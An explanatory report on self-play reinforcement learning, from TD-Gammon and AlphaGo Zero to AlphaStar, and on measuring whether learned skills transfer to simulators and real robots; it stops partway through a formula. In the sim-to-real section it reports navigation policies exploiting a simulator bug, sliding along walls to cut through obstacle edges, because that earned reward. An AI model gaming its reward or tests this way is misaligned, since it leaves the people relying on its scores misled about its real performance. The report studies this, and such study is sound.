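# How far competence learned through self-play transfers to the physical world

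## What do self-play, competence and transfer mean?

Self-play is a way of training an artificial-intelligence system by having it play against current or past copies of itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, *Leveling the Playing Field*, 2019). Self-play became famous through Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned from professional games and self-play, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, beat that version of AlphaGo.

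Engineers now train simulated cars and robots in the same way. How much of what a system learns in such contests still works on a real road or in a real building depends a good deal on what "learns" and "works" mean, and writers on the subject use both words loosely.

### Learning from reward

Self-play normally uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a reward. The policy is the rule that the agent uses to choose an action from an observation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions. A simulator is an environment that consists of a computer program calculating what happens next.

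In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) formally define a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action, based on what the agent observes. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor. They set γ at 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

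For example, in a simple game, two players start with 21 sticks and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last stick wins. The observation is the number of sticks left, and the reward, given only at the end, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The policy can be a table with 21 rows, one for each number of sticks, that starts with random preferences in every row. After each game, the training program makes the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely, without any information about which moves mattered. Good moves occur in wins more often than bad ones, so over many games the table gradually comes to favour them.

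### An opponent that keeps up

In self-play, the same policy plays both sides of a game. Suppose two players take turns removing one to three sticks, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The policy first learns to take all the sticks when three or fewer are left. Once its opponent has learned this too, leaving one to three sticks always loses, and the policy learns to leave four. When both sides know this, it learns to leave eight, because the opponent must then leave five, six or seven, and the policy can answer each of those by leaving four. It then learns to leave twelve, sixteen and twenty. Each step becomes clear only when the opponent has mastered the one before it.

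A learner learns much less from a fixed opponent. Suppose the opponent always removes sticks at random. Leaving it five sticks is a mistake, but a learner that plays the remaining moves well still wins eight games in nine, so the pressure to correct the mistake is weak. The same move loses every time against an opponent that leaves four sticks whenever it can.

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks of rising difficulty. Bansal and colleagues argue that self-play supplies a "perfect" one, because a copy of the learner is never much too strong or too weak an opponent. They tried this on simulated bodies in a simulated physical world. In their sumo task, two figures faced each other in a ring. A figure that knocked the other down or pushed it out received +1,000 and the loser received −1,000. Both received −1,000 for a draw. Across this and three similar contests, the figures learned to block,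 duck, tackle and fool their opponents, although the reward had no term for many of these behaviours.

"Perfect" overstates it, because the training needed two fixes. A humanoid figure that moves its 17 powered joints at random almost never wins, so it has little to learn from. The researchers first rewarded basics such as standing up and moving forward, then phased out this reward over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The second problem was that when each agent trained against the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked better.

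Once a policy for the stick game leaves its opponent a multiple of four sticks whenever it can, more games will teach it nothing. Self-play makes a task harder only in ways the game already allows, so even a perfect player of the stick game has had no practice at physically picking up a stick.

### A Go board and a stranger's kitchen

Canaan and colleagues observe that games suit this kind of training because they come with a formal representation and often with an explicit reward. Here, a structured game is a task with fixed rules, a limited set of moves and an unambiguous result. Go is a clear example. An open-ended physical environment is a real place where nobody has listed the objects, events and goals in advance, and where a mistake may be permanent. An unfamiliar kitchen that needs clearing up is about as clear an example of this.

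| | Go | Clearing a stranger's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed, complete and short enough to program | Physics plus the household's habits, which nobody has written down |
| Observation | The whole board, exactly | Whatever cameras and touch sensors pick up; cupboards are shut and a pan may be hot |
| Actions | At most 362: one of 361 points, or a pass | Continuous movements of arms and fingers, with varying force |
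| Resets | Instant and free | Someone has to dirty the dishes again, and a broken glass stays broken |
| Success | The rules name the winner | The owner has to be satisfied |

Resets may matter most for self-play, because it needs so many attempts. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used 5,000 specialised chips to generate 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A robot that cleared one kitchen every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 400 years to make as many attempts. A thousand robots would need about five months.

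So engineers turn to simulators. A simulated kitchen resets instantly, but somebody has to build it, and the policy gets no practice with anything the builder leaves out, such as a slippery wet plate or a drawer that sticks. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on real hardware. Canaan and colleagues report that Tesauro, three decades ago, named robot motor control as a possible use for TD-Gammon's method, but warned that scarce data and the lack of a forward model (a program that predicts what each action will lead to) might limit its success.

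Judging success is a separate difficulty that a better physics engine would not remove. The rules of Go determine who won, but in the kitchen someone has to decide whether the half-full glass is rubbish, whether the good knives may go in the dishwasher, and how clean is clean enough, and then express all this as a number that a training program can use. The kitchen also has no opponent, so a designer who wanted to use self-play there would first have to invent a contest whose winner is also good at clearing kitchens.

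Many tasks fall between these two cases. Simulated sumo has a clear winner, like Go, but movement is continuous and the agent observes only part of its world. Driving has written rules, but there is no complete list of what can appear on the road.

### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued for years that people mistake a machine's performance for competence. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) uses chess as an example. Dozens of programs that run on a laptop have higher ratings than any human has ever reached, but Brooks says they have "nowhere near human level competence at chess". They cannot explain why one kind of move tends to be good, and they can teach a person only by serving as a practice opponent.

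Two years later, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks explained where the error comes from. If a passer-by in a foreign city gives a visitor confident and sensible directions, the visitor assumes that the same person can also explain how to pay on the bus. This is a reasonable assumption about people, who usually have both kinds of knowledge if they have one. Brooks criticized the public for making the same assumption about machines. A program of that time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but had no way to answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee.

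The Frisbee example is out of date, because current models that handle both images and text answer such questions easily. But the warning still applies. Good performance on one task is weak evidence that a machine will do well on related tasks, so those need to be tested too.

Performance is a good score in one test, while competence is ability that holds across the range of situations a task can present. Brooks's own usage of competence seems to also require that the player can explain the game and knows it is playing one. Leaving out those requirements makes competence something experiments can settle. A Go program with no notion of what a game is could still count as competent at Go if it copes with every sort of opponent and position, not just the sorts it met in training.

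In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) in effect proposes testing physical competence by whether a robot can manage in a new house without rehearsal. He writes that four-year-olds can walk into a house for the first time, find their way through the clutter, and open doors with handles of a kind they have never seen. He says robots could not yet do this at the start of 2026, and that the humanoids that dance and somersault in videos have practised each stunt for exactly the floor and walls in the shot. Brooks is a committed sceptic, and his claims are sweeping (he says the acrobatic humanoids do no real-time sensing at all), but the test seems right whether or not one accepts his verdict on current robots.

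### Moving a policy and moving a method

Brooks also claimed in the MIT Technology Review essay that a small change in a game's rules throws off AlphaGo but not people, which researchers can test directly. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argued that AlphaZero could not handle variations of a game without further training. AlphaZero's admirers pointed out that it had mastered three different games. Both can be true, because "transfer" can mean either that a trained system can handle a changed game or that the same learning method works for different games.

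AlphaZero demonstrated method transfer, meaning that the same training procedure produces a good new policy from scratch in a new setting. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm, one network design and one set of training settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to suit each game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the leading chess program Stockfish and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo, and won 60 against an earlier AlphaGo Zero. But each game had its own network, which started with random weights, trained only on that game and never played the other two.

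Policy transfer means using an already trained policy in a new setting, with or without further training. AlphaZero's chess network could not play shogi, because the chess and shogi networks have different inputs and outputs. The chess network has outputs for 4,672 possible moves on an 8×8 board, while the shogi network has outputs for 11,259 on a 9×9 board.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) removed that obstacle in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used an AlphaZero-like method to train networks that accept boards of any size, and wrote a procedure for matching inputs and outputs that mean the same thing in two games, such as "my piece stands here". This let them run zero-shot tests, which try a policy in a new setting without further training there. The transferred network played against one that had trained for 20 hours on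 the target game itself, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

Networks transferred to a different game usually had a win rate close to 0%, but there were exceptions among closely related games. Networks from several line-making games won more than 30% of their games at Connect 6, and a network trained on Minishogi, a small-board form of shogi, won 97% at full shogi. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the transfer. Games on small boards run faster, so a network trained on one generally gets through more training in the same 20 hours, and the network it beat may have been undertrained.

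Tests of transfer between versions of a single game suggest that Brooks's claim is about half right. Networks moved to a larger board often played competitively and sometimes won every game. When the board's shape or the winning condition changed, win rates without further training were clearly above 0% in only a few cases. Further training did not always make up for poor transfer. Networks that had learned Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, trained for another 20 hours on ordinary Hex, but in many cases they still lost most of their ordinary Hex games to networks that had never trained on the diagonal version.

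People often confuse the two kinds of transfer, usually by mistaking a success of the method for a success of the policy. For example, "It learned chess, shogi and Go" sounds like a description of one versatile player. Canaan and colleagues cite a press article that moved from AlphaGo Zero's results to worries that the same AI would generalise to defence and the military industry. The rest of this report separates the two kinds because they require different work. To transfer a method to a new physical task, engineers still have to supply a simulator, a reward and, for self-play, a contest, and then train again. A transferred policy keeps the skill it has already learned. Running a simulator-trained policy on a real robot is policy transfer, and the test is zero-shot if the robot gets no real-world practice first.

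## How did AlphaGo Zero learn, and what did its method depend on?

AlphaGo Zero played games against itself, choosing each move by searching through possible continuations. A training program then adjusted the weights of its neural network, the millions of numbers that determine the network's output, so that the network's first guess came closer to the search's result. The improved network made the next searches better, and this cycle continued for millions of games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 Nature paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method.

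AlphaGo Zero combined search with an evaluation of positions, an approach that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. IBM's Deep Blue used the same approach to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote Deep Blue's evaluation rules, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate positions entirely from games against itself.

### How the search picks a move

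The network takes as input the current Go position and the seven before it, because the rules forbid some repetitions and the current position alone would not show them. It has two outputs. The move probabilities, p, are 362 numbers, one for each possible move, with higher numbers for moves that look more promising. The value, v, is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is.

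Tree search improves on the network's two immediate judgements by looking ahead. The search tree starts from the current position and has a branch for each possible move, leading to a new position with branches of its own. In each of many simulations, the search follows branches until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, runs the network on that position, and adds it to the tree. It then uses the new v to update the average value of every move on the path. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from each new position, but AlphaGo Zero relied on v alone.

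At every branching point, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c·P·√(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value, for the player making the move, of the positions that earlier simulations reached through it. P is the move's probability in the network's output p. N is the number of times simulations have followed the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly examined.

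Suppose that c is 1 and that simulations have passed through a position 100 times, so √(ΣN) is 10. Move A has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.2 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 10/81, or about 0.52. Move B has a Q of 0.3, a P of 0.6 and 20 visits, so its score is 0.3 + 0.6 × 10/21, or about 0.59. The search tries B next, even though A has a higher Q, because the network gave B a higher P and B has had fewer visits. If further visits to B also average 0.3, its score falls below A's after seven of them, and the search returns to A.

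AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. If the search in the example stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, although the network had given B three times the probability of A. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picked moves at random in proportion to π, which kept the games varied. After that it nearly always played the most visited move. Random noise made up a quarter of P at the top of the tree, so that the search occasionally tried moves the network had rated as unlikely.

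### Training on the search's answers

When a game ended, the program scored it and stored three things for every position: the position itself, the search probabilities π and the result z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusted the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures the error in the predicted result. If v was 0.4, it is 0.36 after a win and 1.96 after a defeat. The term −π·log p multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds these up and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. In the example it starts at about 1.39, and it would drop to 0.50 if the network learned to give A 0.8 and B 0.2. The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from memorising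 individual games: θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a small constant, 0.0001. (The paper uses the letter c for this constant as well as for the one in the search.)

The stick-game player learned only who won. AlphaGo Zero's network also got a separate correction for each position, based on 1,600 looks ahead, which gave it far more to learn from.

A round of training could still produce a weaker network, so the researchers had each new version play 400 games against the best one so far. The new version replaced the best only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version generated the next 25,000 games, and training drew its positions from the latest 500,000 games.

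### What three days of training produced

AlphaGo Zero's first training run started from random moves, lasted about three days and generated 4.9 million games. After three hours the program was greedily trying to capture stones, as human beginners do. It went on to discover many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer some that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long chains of forced captures, surprisingly late, although they are among the first things people learn in Go.

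After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played it against the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, running on 4 specialised chips against its opponent's 48. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used nearly the same method but started from human games.

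AlphaGo Zero is considered superhuman because it beat closely related programs that had beaten people. Ratings based only on games between these programs came out unrealistically high, so the researchers tied their rating scale to the AlphaGo versions' matches against human players.

DeepMind also tested whether human games would have been a better teacher. A network of the same design, trained to copy expert moves, correctly predicted 54% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49% for the self-trained network after three days of training. But the self-trained player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours. Training on human moves rewards a network for matching those moves even when they are mistakes.

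Much of the program's playing strength came from its search rather than its network. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The program therefore needed the rules of Go after training as well as during it, because without them it could not have searched and would have lost more than 2,000 Elo points.

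AlphaGo Zero's researchers qualify the claim that it learned "without human knowledge". They gave the program the exact rules, the list of legal moves in every position, a way to score finished games, a network laid out to match the grid of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, describes it as learning from scratch apart from the rules. Nobody disputes what the program was given, but researchers still disagree about how much AlphaGo Zero proved.

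### Taking away the aids

AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go, did without several of these aids. It dropped the rotations and reflections because chess positions do not keep their meaning when rotated. It also dropped the 400-game test and let the newest network generate all the games. Because draws are common in chess, v predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Those four hours involved a lot of computation, since the 5,000 chips generating games produced 44 million games of chess in nine hours. AlphaZero still needed perfect knowledge of the rules, both to encode positions and moves and to work out during the search what each move would lead to.

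MuZero removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that planning programs which need the rules or an accurate simulator cannot go straight into robotics or industrial control, where nobody has either. MuZero learns a substitute, in three parts:

- A representation function turns what the program has observed so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
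- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- A prediction function turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does with a board.

The search works much as before, except that it steps through hidden states instead of legal positions. To train the three functions, the researchers took moves from past games, ran the functions five steps forward, and compared the predictions at each step with the search probabilities, results and rewards that had actually followed. A hidden state only has to lead to the right predictions, so it doesn't need to look like a board.

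MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. Its learned model of Go still worked well when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The same method set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games, but searching helped much less there. The benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the researchers suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate. Inaccurate models could also be a problem for physical tasks, which are harder to predict than an Atari screen. This version of MuZero also assumed that each action has one definite outcome, and it did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

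MuZero still needed an environment with the true rules to practise in. In each real game, as opposed to the ones it imagined, it sent its moves to that environment, which returned the next observation and the reward. It could learn what a Go move does only because a correct Go program returned the result millions of times. The Atari record took 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years at the console's 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data took 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days, and reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, against 2,041% for the full version. A real robot could conceivably practise one task nonstop for 39 days, if its early mistakes didn't damage it too badly to continue.

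### What theory promises

Silver and colleagues say that the AlphaGo Zero method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. It has perfect information if both players can see everything that matters, as in Go but not in poker.

Two-player zero-sum games come with an unusual guarantee. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot be beaten on average, whoever the opponent is, provided that the players take turns at any advantage such as moving first. (In the stick game the first player can always win by taking one stick and leaving 20, so the proviso matters.)

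In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, at random. Whatever the opponent plays, one of the three moves wins, one loses and one draws, so the average result is zero. The opponent can't improve on that by studying the player's past moves, because they don't predict the next one.

Even with this guarantee, a player may not get the best possible result. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium player still averages zero, while a player who noticed the pattern could win every game with paper. The guarantee also applies only to an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has worked out for Go on a full-size board. Self-play training pushes a program towards such a strategy but does not prove that the program has reached it, and researchers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs trained in much the same way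 as AlphaGo Zero. The guarantee does not hold with three or more players, or where players can gain by cooperating.

### Going round in circles

Naive self-play, which always trains against the latest version, may not move towards the equilibrium. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy starts by always playing rock. The best reply is to always play paper, so the next version does that. The third version plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, but after three rounds of training the policy is back where it began. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test would not have detected this cycle, because each new version would have won all 400 games.

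Fictitious self-play avoids this problem by training each new version against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. After one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, the best reply to the mixture is paper again, which wins half the time and draws half the time, whereas scissors wins half the time and loses half the time. Scissors becomes worth playing only once paper is common enough. The swings between moves get slower, and the mixture approaches one third of each move. In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium, although the newest policy alone may not.

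Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier researchers had warned of. Self-play was much harder to use in the video game StarCraft II. Two players build bases and armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map, and many strategies beat one rival strategy but lose to another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind addressed these difficulties by training its program AlphaStar in a league of many different opponents.

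The league was designed to produce three main agents, one for each of the game's three races (factions with different units and buildings). A main agent spent 35% of its games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league, favoring those it found hard to beat. Under the simplest version of this weighting, it meets an opponent it beats half the time five times as often as one it beats nine times in ten, and it never meets one it always beats. The other 15% went mainly to opponents it had once been able to beat but no longer could, and to past versions of agents trained to beat it.

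Those specialists, the main exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, so they did not need to be good at StarCraft in general. A main exploiter might discover an unusual early attack that worked, and the main agents then had to learn to stop it. Once an exploiter was winning more than 70% of its games or had reached its time limit, the league saved a copy and the exploiter started over, looking for another weakness. Six league exploiters searched in a similar way for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Over 44 days the league accumulated almost 900 players.

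In smaller experiments on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues measured the effects of these choices separately. Naive self-play reached a rating of 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 of a half-and-half mix of self-play and games against harder past opponents. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mix, so the rating showed almost none of the forgetting. Plain fictitious self-play forgot little, scoring 69% on the same measure, but it learned slowly and its rating reached only 1,143. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mix raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

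The finished agents played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. This is good evidence that they were strong against strangers but, as the researchers acknowledge, weaker evidence that they no longer had exploitable weaknesses, because opponents who did not know whom they were facing could not prepare a strategy for a later game against them.

AlphaStar also differed from AlphaGo Zero in learning from human games. Every agent began by imitating human players from 971,000 recorded games, and was penalized during later training for straying too far from human play. The researchers argue that random exploration would almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well. In the small experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent.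 At least in those experiments, self-play was not enough to get started in StarCraft, even with a perfect simulator, a clear winner and enormous computing power.

### The conditions behind the method

AlphaGo Zero relied on five conditions, and physical settings break them to very different degrees.

The method needs rules, either exact or simulated. AlphaGo Zero applied the exact rules of Go throughout every search. Nearly every physical setting lacks such rules. None exist, for example, for how a wet towel folds or how a worn gear slips. Engineers can partly make up for this by building a simulator or by learning a model, as MuZero does, but both introduce errors, and a long search can build on an error until the plan is useless.

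AlphaGo Zero's method depends on fast, easy repetition and resets, both in its search and across its millions of training games. To compare two moves, the program returns to exactly the same position and tries the other one, repeating this hundreds of times before it plays. On real hardware, neither repetition nor resetting is fast and easy.

AlphaGo Zero's method depends on each game having an unambiguous result. The scoring rules that people use in Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled who owns which territory, so Silver and colleagues trained with a stricter version suited to computers. Robot races and football matches also have clear results, but for tasks such as driving or clearing a kitchen, people have to define what counts as a good result. In driving, for example, somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a slightly smaller risk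 of a crash. Lyre regards the need for people to specify such a target as a clear limit on how general these systems are.

The set of actions has to be closed, meaning that the designers fix in advance everything the policy can do. This condition seems to cause the least trouble. AlphaStar chose from a fixed set of about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a robot's motors also accept only a fixed range of commands, though these can combine into many movements. Problems arise when a job needs something outside that range, such as a tool the robot cannot hold.

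Finally, the method depends on an opponent of matching strength, which a copy of the learner provides in any symmetrical contest. Robot sports can meet this condition. Most physical work cannot, because the difficulty comes from things that do not adapt. A rusted bolt, for example, does not get tighter as the robot gets better at loosening bolts. In traffic, other agents do adapt, but two drivers who avoid a collision both gain, so the game is not zero-sum and the guarantee against being beaten on average does not apply. A policy that has practised only with copies of itself may also have settled on habits, such as who gives way in a narrow street, that human drivers do not share.

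## How do researchers measure whether a skill has transferred?

A policy that does well in a new setting may be using what it learned earlier, or the new setting may be easy. To tell which, researchers give the same task to a learner without the earlier training. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) sets out the usual ways of comparing the two learners, and later surveys repeat most of them.

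### Two learning curves

Suppose a robot arm has learned to stack cups, and engineers now want it to stack bowls. It succeeds in 30% of its first attempts. With practice on bowls, its success rate climbs steadily to 80% after 100 trials and stays there. A second arm has the same network but random starting weights. It succeeds in 5% of its first attempts and needs 250 trials to reach 80%, where it also levels off.

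| Measure | What it compares | Result for the bowls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot success | The score before any training on the new task | 30% |
| Head start ("jumpstart") | The two learners' first scores | 25 percentage points |
| Trials to threshold | Trials needed to reach a chosen score, here 80% | 100 against 250 |
| Final performance | The scores once learning has levelled off | 80% against 80%, so no gain |
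| Transfer ratio | The extra reward collected with transfer, as a share of the reward collected without it | 0.65 over 250 trials |
| Generalisation gap | The score on the training tasks minus the score on held-out ones | 60 points, if the arm stacks cups 90% of the time |

Taylor and Stone calculate the transfer ratio as r = (A − B)/B, where A is the total reward with transfer and B is the total without it. If each success earns one point, the pretrained arm collects 55 points in its first 100 trials and 120 in the next 150, for a total of 175. The other arm succeeds in 42.5% of its 250 trials and collects about 106 points.

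This ratio depends heavily on when the experiment stops. Over 1,000 trials, the same two arms would collect 775 and about 706 points, and the ratio would fall to 0.10. Authors also define the ratio differently. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides one learner's final performance by the other's, which gives 1 for the bowls.

Trials to threshold has a similar weakness, because the result depends on the threshold researchers choose. With a threshold of 30%, the pretrained arm needs no trials and the other arm needs 83, but neither arm reaches 85%. Taylor and Stone conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend reporting several.

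They also ask whether to count the earlier training. If the first arm needed 5,000 trials to learn cups and 100 more to learn bowls, it used 5,100 in total, while the arm that went straight to bowls used 250. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the comparison "weak transfer" when it ignores the earlier trials and "strong transfer" when it includes them. For robots that learn by self-play in a simulator, the weak comparison is often the useful one, since 5,000 simulated trials may cost less than an afternoon with real bowls. But it is misleading as evidence that the system learns quickly.

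### What the control rules out

Without the second arm, researchers couldn't tell whether the first arm's 30% start and 100 trials showed transfer, because an untrained arm might have done just as well or better.

Earlier training can slow new learning, an effect called negative transfer. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows this by comparing four transfer set-ups with ordinary training on an Atari video game. Ordinary training reached the target score in 435 epochs (an epoch is a fixed block of training). Two of the transfer set-ups needed only 357 and 319, but the other two needed 746 and 872. Without the figure for ordinary training, the 746-epoch result would have looked like a slow success.

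Zero-shot tests need a control too. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose AI model to control simulated robots, then ran it on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 60% of 30 trials. The same model without the simulated training succeeded in none of 30, so the training almost certainly caused the improvement.

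In another of their tests, a version trained only on one-armed tasks had to line up blocks with two simulated arms. It succeeded in 17.0% of episodes, compared with 13.0% for the control, a model without robot training. Each was tested on at most 200 episodes, so chance could easily explain the difference, and the result is weak evidence of transfer.

This control differs from the one in the bowl example, where the arm had no prior training. Tang and colleagues' base model had already learned a great deal from text and images, so their comparison isolates what the simulated robot training added but doesn't measure how much the earlier training contributed.

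Held-out tests can also mislead when researchers average their results. LIBERO is a set of simulated table-top tasks, and LIBERO-Pro alters them in four ways. Tang and colleagues' model averaged 62.1% success on LIBERO-Pro. π0.5, a robot model that had learned from human demonstrations of every LIBERO task, averaged 53.3% in other researchers' tests. Those averages are fairly close, but when a familiar scene came with a new task, Tang and colleagues' model succeeded in 57.4% of episodes and π0.5 in 0.75%. π0.5 had probably learned to base its movements mostly on the scene rather than the instruction.

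### Checking a simulator against a robot

Researchers do much of their testing in simulators, so they need to know whether simulated scores predict performance on real robots. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) introduced what is now the usual check, which is to test whether a navigation policy that beats another in a simulator also beats it on a robot.

In one study, researchers put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, in three arrangements, and scanned each arrangement into a simulator called Habitat. Nine policies each steered a robot along the same five routes through every arrangement, three times per route, in both the real room and its simulated copy. The 405 real trips took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, while the 405 simulated trips took less than a minute altogether.

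Each policy now had a simulated success rate s and a real success rate r. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between them:

correlation = Σ(s − s̄)(r − r̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(r − r̄)²)

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the nine policies, and each sum runs over the policies. The result is +1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and close to 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

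The correlation between success rates in the simulator and on the real robot was 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. This was partly because a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stops. The policies had learned to exploit the sliding by taking shortcuts that, in effect, ran through the edges of obstacles. Any method that trains for millions of steps in a simulator, including self-play, is liable to find such errors because exploiting them earns reward.

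Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest, at 0.844, with sliding off and no random error. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the same nine policies in the same room to choose the settings and to score them.

Simulated and real scores can correlate perfectly even when the sim-to-real gap is large. If three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in a simulator but 45%, 40% and 35% on a robot, the correlation is 1, although every simulated score is twice the real one. Researchers can use such a simulator to choose between policies, but it predicts failure rates poorly.

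Correlation doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore reports the Mean Maximum Rank Violation as well. For each policy, this metric finds the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages those differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time in the real world, and the simulator swaps the top two. The violations are 10, 10 and 0 points, and the average is about 7. Swapping the best with the worst would raise the average to about 37.

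Later studies have reported both better and worse agreement. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) gives a correlation of −0.475 between scores on a general set of simulated benchmarks and scores on real robots, so higher simulated scores tended to go with lower real ones. With a simulation built to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

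Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, compared scores in simulated houses with 752 real trials from an existing network of robot laboratories, and report an agreement of 0.96 for picking up objects. The agreement was much less certain for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. Both groups were checking simulators they had built.

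Three simulators did less well in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tests the same five policies on nine table-top tasks in each simulator and on a real arm. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. The correlation also depended on what the testers changed. In VLA-Arena, one of the three, it was 0.99 when they reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting or the image quality.

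Five policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, a single correlation of 0.79 from five policies has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. Even with nine policies, Kadian and colleagues' correlation of 0.844 has an interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

### How little twenty trials prove

Success rates have the same problem. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 20 trials. Its measured rate p is 40%, but a policy with a different underlying rate could easily have had the same luck. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval:

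(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

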